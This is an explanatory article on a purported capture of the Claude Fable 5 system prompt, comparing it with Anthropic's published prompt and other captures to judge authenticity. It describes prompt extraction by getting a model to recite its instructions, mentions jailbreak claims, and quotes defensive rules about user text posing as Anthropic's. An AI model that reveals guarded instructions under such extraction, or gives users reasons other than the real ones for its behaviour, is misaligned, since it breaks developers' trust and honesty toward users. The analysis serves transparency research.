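# The text posted as Claude Fable 5's system prompt: checking what it is and what it shows

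## What was posted on 9 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a language model more capable than any it had previously offered to the general public. The same day, a pseudonymous researcher, Pliny the Liberator, posted about 120,000 characters of text on the social network X and the code-sharing site GitHub. Pliny presented the text as the model's system prompt, the instructions that Anthropic places before every conversation. Anthropic publishes a much shorter prompt for the same model, so readers can check part of the posted text against the official version but have to judge the rest by other means.

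### What a system prompt is

A language model works by continuing text. When somebody types a question into a chat product, the question does not reach the model alone. The developer has put instructions in front of it, and the model reads instructions and question together before it writes a word. Those instructions are the system prompt. Vasu Deo Sankrityayan (2026), in *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt*, lists what they settle: tone, format, refusals, tools, personality and limits. Here is an invented one, two lines long, for the website of a town library:

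> You answer visitors' questions about the Millbrook library, in plain English and in under 100 words.
>
> If a visitor asks about a fine, state the amount and add that the desk staff can waive it.

A visitor who asks what happens when a book is overdue does not see these lines, but the answer will probably be short and mention the desk. If the library deletes the second line, the next visitor may not be told about a waiver, even though the model behind the website has not changed.

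The model's weights have stayed the same. They are the very large set of numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model continues any text. A copy of the system prompt does not include them, so it is not a copy of the model. The weights can't be read as sentences and take a great deal of computing to produce, while a system prompt is mostly ordinary prose that an employee can rewrite in an afternoon.

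A user message comes from the person using the product and follows the developer's instructions in the system prompt. Developers train their models to give the system prompt more authority when the two conflict. But both arrive as text, so a user can type something that imitates the developer. In the copy of the posted text that the GitHub user gsans (2026) stored as *Mythos system prompt*, one passage warns Claude that users can add content to their own messages and attribute it to Anthropic, and tells Claude to treat such content with caution when it pushes against Claude's values.

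Chat products also give their models tools, such as a web search or a program that creates files. Each tool has a tool definition, a structured description that tells the model what the tool does and what inputs it takes. The definition of a search tool might give the tool's name, a sentence on when to use it, and a note that it needs a search phrase. In a product with many tools, they can easily take up more of the system prompt than instructions on how to behave toward users, which is one reason a prompt can grow to the length of a short book.

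In the launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic describes its classifiers as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. The main model reads its system prompt, but it does not read the classifiers. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means harvesting a model's abilities on a large scale to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers in Fable's place and the user receives a notice. This is called a fallback. Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions.

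A developer uses a system prompt to instruct the model, which may fail to comply, whereas a classifier acts from outside the main model, regardless of what that model would have done. The posted text connects the two in one section, which covers reminders that Anthropic may send to Claude when a classifier fires.

### Pliny the Liberator and CL4R1T4S

Pliny was well known before Fable 5, mainly for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent. The technology news site VentureBeat reported one example in its introduction to a May 2024 interview. Within about four hours of OpenAI presenting GPT-4o, Pliny had posted a prompt that bypassed the model's guardrails, using the name "Pliny the Prompter" and the X account @elder_plinius. The same account posted the Fable 5 text, also on the day of the model's launch.

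Pliny keeps a separate collection of system prompts in *CL4R1T4S* (elder-plinius, 2025), a public GitHub repository opened on 4 March 2025 under the slogan "system prompt transparency for all". The name is the Latin *claritas*, clarity, with digits in place of some letters. SourceForge, a software directory, describes the repository as an archive of extracted system prompts, internal guidelines and behavioural instructions, arranged by company or product. By June 2025 its stated coverage included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity, along with coding agents such as Cursor and Devin.

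elder-plinius gives the purpose as "In order to trust the output, one must understand the input." elder-plinius argues that a growing number of people trust AI as a source, that companies shape its behaviour through long instructions the public does not see, and that these instructions can therefore affect what the public believes and does. elder-plinius says the prompts define, among other things, the topics a model may not discuss, the personas it must adopt, and how its developers tell it "to lie, refuse, or redirect".

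The argument reasonably holds that people have an interest in knowing the instructions behind the answers they rely on, but it also presumes that those instructions include orders to lie. An archive of invented prompts would defeat its own purpose, so Pliny has a motive to post accurate text. That motive doesn't establish that the Fable 5 file is accurate or complete.

### The post, its date and its size

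In *Claude Fable 5's system prompt leaked*, Pliny the Liberator announced a prompt of "~120,000 characters" and pasted its opening into the post. The excerpt began with an instruction never to use voice-note blocks, followed by information about Anthropic's products. The post also linked to the complete file in the CL4R1T4S repository. A stored copy of the post is dated 9 June 2026, 3:44 PM.

The date on the post shows that it went up on 9 June 2026. The file contains the same date, in a passage on the limits of Claude's knowledge that gives the current date as Tuesday, June 09, 2026. If the text is genuine, Anthropic's software filled in that date when the conversation began. Some later accounts give a different day. For example, *Fable 5 Pwned* (Syed Ahmer Shah, 2026), written on 12 June, puts the post at "some point on June 10", the morning after the launch.

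The confusion has two likely sources. The stored copy shows no time zone, and if 3:44 PM is Pacific time, it was already 10 June in Berlin, Karachi and Delhi. Pliny also posted a second thread on 10 June, claiming to have jailbroken the model, and the two soon circulated together. AlphaSignal's newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents* dates them separately, placing the prompt within about a day of the release and the jailbreak thread the day after that.

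| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Pliny posts the text on X, with a link to the file on GitHub |
| 10 June | Pliny posts the jailbreak claim |
| 11 June | gsans stores a separate copy of the text |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends access to both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

Anthropic suspended both models three days after the post to comply with US Department of Commerce export controls, not because of the post. It restored them after the Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who follows Anthropic's published prompts on a weblog, quotes a notice from a later published prompt that gives this account. The notice does not mention the posted text.

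Reports differ widely on how many lines the file has. AlphaSignal gives 1,585, while Sankrityayan, writing in mid-July, gives 3,826 for a copy from a public GitHub archive. Line counts depend on where the lines break, so the same text could produce both figures under different formatting. At 120,000 characters, the lines would average about 76 characters in the first case and 31 in the second. The July copy may also have been a different version, but the line counts are not enough to tell. The character counts agree more closely. The copy that gsans stored has about 124,600 characters, including some markup from the web page, which is close to Pliny's round figure of 120,000. In plain English prose, that would be about 20,000 words.

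News of the file spread mostly second-hand. According to TechRound, a British business site, the general public learned of it from another X user, Muhammad Ayan, who wrote that "someone just leaked the full system prompt of Claude Fable 5". Pliny's own post was submitted to the programmers' forum Hacker News, but the submission had no comments when a mirror site saved it. Many readers therefore first saw the text described as the full system prompt, although it was an open question whether it was the prompt and whether it was complete.

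### Opus, Fable and Mythos

The opening of the posted text assigns Fable 5 to a new "Mythos-class model tier" and ranks that tier above Claude Opus. Readers can easily mistake this for a rank above Claude as a whole, which is Anthropic's name for all of its models. The names after "Claude" mark the kind of model, with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus in rising order of capability and the Mythos class above them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* uses the name Claude for every model in its November 2026 list of current models, from Claude Haiku 4.5 up to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the successors of the two June models.

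Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released the first model of the class, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It withheld the model from everyone else because of the harm it could do if misused, but hoped to offer models of that level to all users once the safeguards were strong enough, which led to Fable 5. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Anthropic planned to give some biology researchers access with a different set lifted. The posted text is a little blunter than the announcement about this, describing Mythos 5 as available to approved organisations "without those measures", where Anthropic wrote that it had lifted safeguards "in some areas".

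Anthropic explained how the two models are related in its launch announcement on 9 June, and the posted text links to that announcement. *Claude Fable 5 System Prompt Leaked*, published by Black & White Path, nevertheless credited the file with revealing how closely they are related. Secondary accounts confuse the names in other ways too. For example, the copy by gsans is titled "Mythos system prompt", although its first line names Claude Fable 5.

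The agreement with the announcement is also weak evidence that the text is authentic. A genuine prompt would likely match the announcement, but a forger who had read it could have written the same sentences.

### Why "purported" is the right word

Anthropic appears never to have publicly confirmed or denied that the file is real. Black & White Path reported that the company had repeatedly asked for its removal, but the page gives no evidence for this and dates the release of Fable 5 to June 2024, two years too early, so the report deserves little weight. Such requests, if they happened, would suggest a connection to the file, since companies seldom try to suppress texts that have nothing to do with them. Anthropic's silence is also weak evidence. The company has already published the part of its prompt it wants people to read, so it would gain little by confirming the rest, and a denial would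 lead people to ask what the real text contains.

The only evidence of what the file is comes from Pliny's word and whatever readers can check in the text itself. AlphaSignal carefully wrote of "what he described as" the full prompt. Most headlines and Pliny's own post used the less careful word "leak", which suggests that a document escaped from inside the company, though nothing on the public record points to an insider. "Capture" is a more neutral word for a copy of a model's instructions that someone outside the company has obtained.

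The word "full" needs as much caution as "leak", because Anthropic does not send one fixed document to every user. Even if every character is accurate, Pliny posted the instructions for one account in one product on one day. The text contains that day's date and a statement that Claude has no memories of this user because the user has not turned on the memory feature. Somebody with memory on, or writing a day later, would presumably have received different wording in those places, and perhaps different sections. AlphaSignal adds that the text seems to describe the chat app. Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface or the coding tool Claude Code may get different tools and rules.

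Some of the posted text can be checked against Anthropic's own documentation, which removes much of the doubt about it. The documentation page *System Prompts* publishes the core prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps, including the one for Fable 5. Where the posted text matches that prompt, readers don't have to rely on Pliny.

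## Comparing the posted text with the prompt Anthropic publishes

Copes, in *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, counts 3,283 words in Anthropic's published core prompt for Fable 5, slightly fewer than in the prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It takes about 15 minutes to read. Anthropic publishes the prompt on its documentation site, which also has a Russian edition of the page, *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026). The title and introduction of that edition are in Russian, but the prompt is in English.

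The most convenient version of the posted text is the copy that gsans stored on 11 June, which appears to reproduce the file that Pliny put on GitHub. Its formatting differs from Anthropic's. Anthropic separates the blocks of its prompt with tags, which are labels in angle brackets that mark where a passage begins and ends. In the gsans copy, these labels appear as headings, and curly brackets replace the other angle brackets. One reason to do this is that GitHub can treat text in angle brackets as page code and hide it. Pliny may have made the change, or the model may have made it while repeating its instructions. Either way, the posted text is not a character-for-character record of what the model received, even where every word is right.

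### The nine shared blocks

Anthropic's prompt consists of nine blocks, and the posted text contains all nine, under the same names and in the same order.

The product information block covers what Claude may tell users about itself. It opens with the same sentences in both texts, including the one that assigns Fable 5 to "a new Mythos-class model tier that sits above Claude Opus in capability". Anthropic published that sentence, so the evidence for the new tier doesn't depend on Pliny. The rest of the block lists other Claude products, gives the model names that developers use, and offers advice on writing prompts. Most of this matches too, but the texts differ on advertising and on product questions that the block does not answer.

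The refusals block begins with the principle that Claude can discuss virtually any topic factually. It then limits help with weapons, illegal drugs and malicious code, and creative writing about real public figures. One paragraph instructs Claude not to try to keep users who want to stop talking. These paragraphs are the same in both texts, but only Anthropic's version has a long passage on child safety.

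Five of the blocks match throughout:

- **Legal and financial advice** is a single paragraph. Claude should supply the facts a person needs for a decision, without confident recommendations, and mention that it is not a lawyer or financial advisor.
- **Tone and formatting** asks for warmth, at most one question per response and very few bullet points. Claude should never use bullet points when declining a task, because the extra care of full sentences "helps soften the blow".
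- **User wellbeing** is the longest block. It bars Claude from diagnosing users, from naming methods of suicide in a conversation about safety, and from giving diet figures to somebody who shows signs of an eating disorder. It even corrects one out-of-date helpline.
- **Evenhandedness** governs political and moral questions. If a user asks for an argument in favour of a position, Claude should give the best case its defenders would make and finish with opposing views.
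- **Mistakes and criticism** asks Claude to own its errors without excessive apology. Claude may end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning.

The only visible difference in these five blocks is an apostrophe in the wellbeing block, which is curly on Anthropic's page and straight in the copy by gsans.

The reminders block lists the same six reminders in both texts, but its closing paragraph differs. In the knowledge cutoff block, both texts give the end of January 2026 as the point after which Claude's knowledge is unreliable, and both include the instruction to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to somebody today. The instructions that follow, on recent events, are different.

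| Passage | Anthropic's published prompt | Posted text |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first block | Nothing | A line forbidding Claude to use voice-note blocks |
| Other product questions | Claude has no access to documentation and refers people to Anthropic's websites | Claude searches Anthropic's documentation and answers from it |
| Advertising | Nothing | A paragraph on Anthropic's policy against ads in its products |
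| Child safety | Seven rules and a definition of a minor | Nothing |
| End of the reminders block | 74 words | 47 words with a slightly narrower meaning |
| Recent events | Claude warns that its information may be out of date and suggests web search | Claude searches without asking permission |
| Today's date | A placeholder | Tuesday, June 09, 2026 |

### Three possible explanations

Anthropic's software may have assembled a different prompt for Pliny's session because web search was on. If so, the differences should concern search, or at least some product feature, and other users with the same settings should have received the same wording.

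The model may instead have recited its prompt imperfectly. Sankrityayan explains that people obtain captures like this one by getting a model to repeat its own instructions. A model that repeats a very long text can skip passages, condense sentences or swap one word for another. Such errors could appear anywhere, including in passages unrelated to a product feature, and should vary between captures.

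Pliny may also have edited the text. If so, the changes probably serve a purpose, such as removing something unpleasant or making the company look worse. They should not appear in anyone else's capture unless that person copied from Pliny.

Two other captures help distinguish between these explanations. The first, *Claude System Prompt (claude.ai chat interface)* (2026), is a page that an unnamed user published on claude.ai, with a heading that dates the prompt to 9 June. It comes from an account with memory switched on, whereas Pliny's capture came from one with memory off. The second, *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, compares captures from two models side by side on the website Diffchecker.

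Neither capture is official, and claude.ai labels the first as user-generated and unverified. Its author could have started from Pliny's file, pasted in the child-safety rules from Anthropic's page and taken the memory instructions from somewhere else, though that would have been a lot of work for no obvious gain. The agreement between the captures is therefore some evidence that the text is genuine, but weaker evidence than if they were known to be independent.

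### Search, dates and advertising

The instructions on search fit the first explanation very well. Anthropic evidently wrote the published version for sessions in which search is off, because Claude is supposed to suggest "enabling web search". The posted text instead has Claude search for product details in the first block and for recent events in the last, some 17,000 characters later. A model with a faulty memory might have garbled one of these passages, but it is unlikely to have reversed both instructions consistently. Both other captures match the posted text's search wording for product questions, and the one on claude.ai also matches it for recent events.

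A genuine capture should have a real date where the published prompt has a placeholder, but a careful forger would also have filled one in, so a real date is little evidence of authenticity.

The date's position in the posted text raises a small puzzle about caching, in which a company saves money by reusing the processing it has already done on the unchanged beginning of a prompt. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, observes that the date placeholder in the successor's published prompt comes only a few lines from the end, and that this makes sense for caching. In the posted text, about 100,000 characters follow the date. But the date gives only the day, so the beginning of the prompt would change only at midnight.

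Web search can't explain the line on voice notes, so the first explanation can be right only in a broader form, in which Anthropic's software adds instructions for various features and Anthropic does not publish all of them. Willison's exchange with Fable 5.1 is some evidence for this. When he asked about a rule missing from its published prompt, the model answered that blocks for particular features follow the core prompt, depending on what is enabled in the session. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, but this account matches how the captures look. The voice-note line also appears in both of the other captures and on both sides of the Diffchecker comparison. The Opus 4.8 capture in that comparison describes Opus 4.8 as the newest model available, so the capture must be older than Fable 5, and Pliny did not invent the line for the Fable file.

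The advertising paragraph has a similar history. It states that Anthropic shows no ads in its products. It instructs Claude to refer to "Claude products" when discussing this, because outside developers who build on the model may run their own ads, and to look up the policy on the web before answering. The Opus 4.8 capture has a shorter paragraph to the same effect, while the Fable 5 captures share the longer wording. Editing is a poor explanation, since it is hard to see what anyone would gain by adding such a bland passage. Session assembly is more plausible, because Claude can follow the paragraph's final instruction only with search. Still, it is unclear why Anthropic did not publish the part about its policy without that instruction.

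### The reworded reminders

The paragraph at the end of the reminders block is the most likely example of a recitation error. In both versions, Anthropic promises never to send reminders that loosen Claude's restrictions and notes that users can add text and present it as Anthropic's. The published version then recommends caution toward any tagged content in a user's message, "especially" if it conflicts with Claude's values. The posted version, which is more than a third shorter, mentions caution only for content that conflicts with those values. These differences are unrelated to search and are what one would expect from a model that remembered the gist of the paragraph but not its exact words.

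However, *Claude System Prompt (claude.ai chat interface)* contains the same 47 words in the same order. If two people captured the prompt separately, it would be a strange coincidence for the model to condense one paragraph identically both times and repeat the surrounding paragraphs accurately. Both captures come from the same model, which may well repeat its errors, but the more natural reading is that the shorter paragraph was in the prompt the model received.

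Anthropic would then have had two versions in use on the same day, perhaps because it revised one and not the other. The differences in the knowledge cutoff block are some evidence of this too. In the block's first two sentences, the published prompt twice uses "it" where both the posted text and the claude.ai capture repeat Claude's name. Writers often make changes like these when revising a draft. This reasoning assumes that the second capture is independent, so a recitation error remains possible for the reminders. Deliberate editing seems the least likely of the three explanations, because the change serves no purpose.

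### The missing child-safety block

Anthropic's child-safety rules prohibit romantic or sexual content involving minors and anything that facilitates grooming. Several of them cover how Claude should refuse. If Claude notices that it is reinterpreting a request to make it acceptable, it should take that as a signal to refuse. After one such refusal, it should stay very cautious for the rest of the conversation. It should also state the principle behind a refusal without revealing what triggered it.

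None of this appears in the copy by gsans. In Anthropic's prompt, the block comes between a sentence about discussing virtually any topic and one about conversations that feel risky, but in the copy the second sentence directly follows the first. Pliny's post on X is also missing the block, so gsans did not cause the gap.

This is the one difference that the session explanation explains poorly. The capture on claude.ai comes from a session with search on and has all seven child-safety rules in Anthropic's wording. The Diffchecker comparison shows child-safety rules for both models, and those on the Fable side appear to be the same seven. Anthropic also had a particular reason to include them. In its safety report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it found room for improvement in some areas of child safety and wrote that changes to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with the issue. If Anthropic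 was relying on the prompt for this, it probably would not have left the rules out of some sessions on launch day. It might have been testing different prompts on different users, but there is no other evidence of that.

Imperfect recitation is more plausible, though an ordinary memory lapse would be unlikely to start and end exactly at the edges of a block. A refusal to repeat the block would produce a clean gap. The last of the seven rules forbids Claude to explain which cues it reacts to or where it draws the line, even in its private reasoning. A model that followed this rule strictly might repeat everything else and skip the block. But the user who published the capture on claude.ai evidently got the block from somewhere, and if the model recited it there, the rule did not always prevent recitation.

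Pliny could equally have cut the block out, which would also leave a clean gap. Pliny might not have wanted to circulate a passage about child abuse, or might have worried that X would restrict the post, but both motives are guesses. An attempt to make Anthropic look negligent would have been easy to expose, since Anthropic publishes the rules on its own website.

It therefore remains unclear whether the model refused to reproduce the child-safety instructions or Pliny cut them, but the posted text is incomplete either way. Anyone who read only that text would wrongly conclude that Fable 5 had no dedicated child-safety instructions in the chat app. Readers can spot the gap only because Anthropic publishes the same section. If Pliny or the model left out a passage from the part Anthropic doesn't publish, readers have no official text to check it against.

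### How much the two texts overlap

The published prompt has about 22,000 characters and the posted text about 120,000, so the published prompt is roughly 18% as long. This ratio compares only length and would be the same if the two texts had no sentences in common, so it does not measure how much of the prompt Anthropic discloses or how much of Pliny's file readers can verify.

The two texts share about 17,000 characters almost word for word, which is nearly four-fifths of the published prompt but only about a seventh of the posted one. The published prompt also has a child-safety block of roughly 2,700 characters that is missing from the posted text, and about 1,800 characters on product questions, reminders and recent events that have no close match there.

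The true length of the Fable 5 prompt is not 120,000 characters, because the file lacks at least one block that Anthropic says is in the core prompt, and the length varies with the session. For example, the prompt captured on claude.ai had a long section on using memories where Pliny's had two lines.

### What a match proves

If Anthropic's page was online before Pliny posted, Pliny could have copied the shared passages from it. The page is dated 9 June 2026 with no time, and the stored copy of Pliny's post has the same date and an afternoon time.

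The current page is probably newer than either. Anthropic used to keep all its prompts on a single page, and Willison found on 2 September that it had moved them to a separate page for each model. The dates on those pages mark versions of a prompt. The Haiku 4.5 page, for example, has one version from October 2025 and another from January 2026. So 9 June may not be the day the Fable 5 text first appeared on the site.

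Willison's public history of the prompts can't show which of the two texts came first on 9 June, because Willison backdates each entry to match the date Anthropic gives. In April, Willison (2026) compared the published prompt for Opus 4.7 with its predecessor a few days after the model's release, so Anthropic evidently publishes its prompts quickly. But a gap of days is too coarse to order two texts from the same day. The order remains unknown, though a copy of the documentation site archived on the morning or evening of 9 June could settle it.

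If the post came first, Pliny must have had access to the real text, most likely through the model, because nobody outside Anthropic could have made up 17,000 characters that later turned out to match the official prompt almost word for word. If the page came first, a genuine capture and a text pasted together in a few minutes would match it equally well, so the match gives no reason to prefer either explanation. A cautious reader should assume that the page came first until somebody shows otherwise.

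The differences are better evidence of extraction than the matches. To produce the posted text from the official page, a copier would have had to remove the child-safety rules, rewrite two blocks for a session with search, and shorten the paragraph on reminders for no apparent reason. An ordinary copy and paste would also have kept the curly apostrophe, though many programs straighten these automatically. The copier could have taken the voice-note line from the older Opus 4.8 capture, but its paragraphs on advertising and product questions are worded differently, so the copier would have had to rewrite those too. A genuine capture from a session with search on explains nearly all of this except the missing block, and is probably the source of the shared part of the file.

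Whichever text came first, the match cannot confirm the roughly 100,000 characters that have no official counterpart. The match would look the same if someone had added invented tool definitions after a genuine core prompt.

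## Checking the part that Anthropic did not publish

Most of the 100,000 characters without an official counterpart define Claude's tools or set rules for searching the web, making files and connecting to other apps. The best evidence for them would be a recording of what the chat app sends to the model. The other sources of evidence, roughly from strongest to weakest, are copies that other people made, the product's known features and behaviour, Claude's own account of its instructions, and Pliny's record with other models.

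### Recording what the software sends

Recording a request shows what the developer's software sent, with no risk that a model skipped or reworded anything. This is practical for Claude Code because it runs on the user's computer and sends its instructions from there. For the chat app, Anthropic's servers presumably add the prompt after the user's message leaves the browser, so a recording on the user's device would miss it.

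Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports the length of Claude Code's prompt for several models. With Opus 4.8, the prompt has 830 words when memory is on and 514 when it is off. Fable 5 also gets a shortened prompt. The author put the prompts and the capture method in a public repository, so others can repeat the work.

None of this confirms any line of Pliny's file. A coding tool has little use for recipes or sports scores, and Anthropic can write separate instructions for each product. But the word counts show that one setting can change a Claude prompt by hundreds of words, so two captures can differ a lot and both be genuine.

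### Copies that other people made

If two people capture a prompt separately, a passage that appears in both copies is unlikely to be invented. The most useful copy for this check belongs to asgeirtj, a GitHub user who keeps a popular archive of captured prompts. Sankrityayan, who worked from that copy, describes detailed child-safety rules, which Pliny's file lacks, and a long section on memory, where Pliny's file has two lines. The copy also opens with a budget of 190,000 tokens (words or parts of words), apparently a cap on how much text the session may process. So asgeirtj cannot simply have copied Pliny's file, although parts of that copy could still come from it.

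The Fable capture in the Diffchecker comparison *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff* is probably a repost of asgeirtj's, so it probably isn't further confirmation. It begins with the same token budget and puts the prompt's tags between backticks. This unusual habit also appears in asgeirtj's file for the next model, Fable 5.1, as quoted in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026). Excluding the Diffchecker text leaves three copies that may be independent.

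| | Pliny's file | asgeirtj's file | claude.ai capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines reported | 1,585 | 3,826 | None |
| Opening | Voice-note line | Token budget, then voice-note line | Voice-note line |
| Child-safety rules | Missing | Present | Present |
| Memory instructions | Two lines | Full section | Full section, examples summarised |
| Tools | 18 | No count reported | 23 |

All three require Claude to read a file of best practices, called a skill, before it creates a document, and to let the user choose between outside apps. They also strictly limit quotations from search results. Sankrityayan and *Claude System Prompt (claude.ai chat interface)* both give the limit as fewer than 15 words. PaperAgent's *Best Practices for Building Long‑Running Claude Fable 5 Agents* gives the limit in Pliny's file as 15 characters, which is probably a mistake, since 15 characters would allow only two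 or three words.

Pliny's file and the claude.ai capture also share arbitrary details. Both name the same folders for uploads, drafts and finished files. Both allow an app built by Claude to store entries of up to 5 megabytes under names of up to 200 characters. Both require such an app, if it calls Claude, to use Claude Sonnet 4, an old model by June 2026, and to request at most 1,000 tokens. Two people would not guess the same details, so either both texts come from the same prompt or one was copied from the other.

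Copying is hard to rule out. The claude.ai user could not have taken the memory section from Pliny, but could have found it in asgeirtj's file, which has the same ban on phrases such as "I can see" and the same warning about stored notes that tell Claude always to agree. Still, the capture probably comes from a real session, because near the end the model offers to paste the user's stored memories in full. That offer could easily be left over from a saved answer, and someone assembling a text from other people's files would have had no reason to write it.

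### Conflicting line and tool counts

Missing content probably explains only part of why Pliny's file has 1,585 lines and asgeirtj's has 3,826. The memory section and the child-safety rules are in asgeirtj's file but not in Pliny's. However, if the 2,241 extra lines were as long as the average line in Pliny's file, they would hold about 170,000 characters, more than everything Pliny posted. A memory section and a few more tools are unlikely to need that much space.

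Line breaks therefore probably account for most of the gap. Developers write tool definitions in JSON, a format for structured data in which the same definition can fill one line or thirty. PaperAgent estimates that such definitions take up about 46% of the lines in Pliny's file, so a different layout would change the total considerably. AlphaSignal and PaperAgent both give the lower figure, 1,585, but PaperAgent links to AlphaSignal's article, so both may rely on a single count.

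The tool counts are easier to reconcile. PaperAgent names 18 tools in Pliny's file, including ones for web search, weather, recipes and maps. The claude.ai capture names the same 18 and five more:

- two that search past chats
- one that edits Claude's memories
- two that draw diagrams and other visuals inside a reply

Three of the five depend on features that may have been off in Pliny's account, and memory was certainly off. The other two may also depend on a setting, though neither capture mentions one. The claude.ai capture's own description lists "~20 tool definitions", so a report of "20+" tools could easily be a loose description of a similar session.

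*The System Prompt Architecture Behind Anthropic's "Mythos" Tier*, a post on the forum of the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives a count of 22 tools but does not list them. Pliny's 18 plus the past-chat and visual tools would make 22, but the post gives the prompt's size as 120 kilobytes, the same as Pliny's file, so the tools in that file may just have been counted differently. A figure of 30 also circulates. A session could have 30 tools if the user had connected a calendar, an email account and similar services, each of which brings its own tools, but 30 is almost certainly wrong as a count of Pliny's file.

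### How accurately a model recites its prompt

Readers can check a recitation against the core prompt that Anthropic published, and the claude.ai capture matches that part very closely. According to a note at the top of the capture, the tool definitions are summaries but everything else is "the actual instruction text".

The note is wrong. Breunig quotes Fable 5's rule on how many searches to run, which Anthropic has not published. The rule is 116 words long in Breunig's quotation and 52 in the claude.ai capture. Both versions call for one search for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. Both also give the same two examples of open-ended questions, one about video games and one about a branch of machine learning, but the capture shortens them and leaves out two sentences. The capture also recommends Anthropic's Research feature for tasks that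 need 20 or more searches, which is not in the passage Breunig quotes.

Breunig may have quoted a later version of the prompt, which could explain some of the differences, but not the arrows that replace verbs in the capture or the bracketed summaries where the memory examples should be. These look like a model's notes. So in a single answer, the model copied one part of its prompt almost perfectly, condensed another, and described both as the original text.

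One passage is too little to calculate an error rate, but it gives readers reason not to assume that the other 100,000 characters of Pliny's file are accurate just because the 17,000 they can check are. Pliny's file is probably less condensed than the claude.ai capture, since it is longer but covers fewer features. That doesn't mean every sentence in it is accurate.

Comparing captures is a good way to catch inventions, since a model that made up a folder name in one session would probably make up a different one in the next. It is much less useful for catching omissions, because a model that tends not to repeat a certain passage may leave it out of every capture.

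LeakHub, an open-source platform for checking captured prompts, uses a formal rule for this kind of comparison. It treats a prompt as verified when at least two users submit texts that are 85% alike. For a prompt of 120,000 characters, the two texts could differ by very roughly 18,000. The missing child-safety block has only about 2,700 characters, so a copy without it could pass as a match for a copy with it. The rule also doesn't establish that the two users worked separately. LeakHub awards 50 points for verifying somebody else's submission, which gives users a small incentive to resubmit a text they found online.

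### Known features and behaviour

The published core prompt mentions web search, file creation, artifacts (documents and small apps that Claude makes beside the chat), memory and search of past chats. A longer prompt should explain how Claude uses these features, and Pliny's file does so for the ones that were turned on. This is only weak evidence that the file is genuine, because a forger would have started from the same list.

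The tool names are somewhat better evidence. In April, two months before Fable 5 came out, Willison published a list of tools he had obtained from Opus 4.7. Nine of the first ten names on it are also in Pliny's file, and the tenth is one of the past-chat tools in the claude.ai capture. The tools therefore appear to be real. But the list was public, so a forger could have used it, and matching names do not show that the pages of instructions accompanying them in Pliny's file are genuine.

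Breunig's comparison gives a reason to doubt the captured text. Anthropic advises people to simplify their instructions drastically for Fable 5, yet the captured search rule specifies the number of searches and then largely repeats itself. Anthropic may well have carried the rule over from an older model, as it apparently did with the tools. In the Fable 5.1 capture, a single sentence without numbers replaces the whole passage, as one would expect if Anthropic had later simplified it.

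A model's behaviour can be very strong evidence that its prompt contains a particular instruction when that instruction includes something arbitrary. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 has an example in which a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl with a comet's tail. Willison typed in the parent's request and got nearly the same reply, including the axolotl. If he had known the example only from an anonymous capture, that reply would have been strong evidence that the example was genuine.

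A similar test of Pliny's file might ask Claude to build an app that calls Claude, then check whether the code uses Sonnet 4 and the 1,000-token limit. The old model name alone would prove little, since Claude could have learned it in training, but seeing both details in repeated conversations would be hard to explain without an instruction. A failed test would be less informative, because Anthropic revises its prompts and may have changed these details since June. Most behaviour is far less distinctive, which makes it weaker evidence of what the prompt contains. For example, Claude may check the weather before answering a question about the weekend because it has a weather tool, whatever the instructions for that tool say.

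### The end_conversation exchange

The easiest check is to ask the model. In September, Willison noticed that Fable 5.1's published prompt no longer mentioned end_conversation, a tool that lets Claude close a chat. He asked the model about it, and the answer gave detailed rules. If a user asks to end the chat, Claude first confirms that the user understands this is permanent. If a user is persistently abusive, Claude tries several times to redirect the conversation, then gives a clear warning, and closes the chat only if the abuse continues. According to the answer, these rules come from an unpublished block that Anthropic adds after the core prompt. Willison concluded that crucial parts of the prompt remain unpublished.

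He was probably right, but the model's account is weak evidence for it. A language model can write a fluent description of its instructions even when the description is wrong. The published Fable 5 prompt, dated 9 June 2026, mentions the tool, and Fable 5.1's knowledge runs to the end of that month, so it could also have learned about the tool in training.

Instructions can also influence how a model talks about itself. The Opus 4.8 capture in *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff* includes a rule that the model should not attribute its behaviour to its system prompt, on the grounds that users cannot see the prompt and would find this confusing. If the rule is genuine, a model that follows it may give reasons for its behaviour other than the real ones.

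In an earlier post on Claude Opus 4, Willison called asking models about themselves "mostly a bad idea". He now uses GPT-5.6 Luna to summarise changes to Claude's prompts, partly because it is cheap but mainly because Claude's own prompt might bias its summaries.

One detail does count in favour of the model's answer. The published Fable 5 prompt instructs Claude to give a single warning before ending an abusive conversation, but Fable 5.1 described several attempts at redirection first, so it was evidently not just repeating the older rule. It may have been reading a newer rule or embellishing.

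The official text itself contains better evidence of unpublished instructions. Anthropic tells Fable 5 that it can use the end_conversation tool, but the published prompt never defines that tool. A model needs a definition to know how to call a tool, so Anthropic must supply one somewhere else. This argument does not depend on anything Claude says about itself, but it does not show what the missing text contains.

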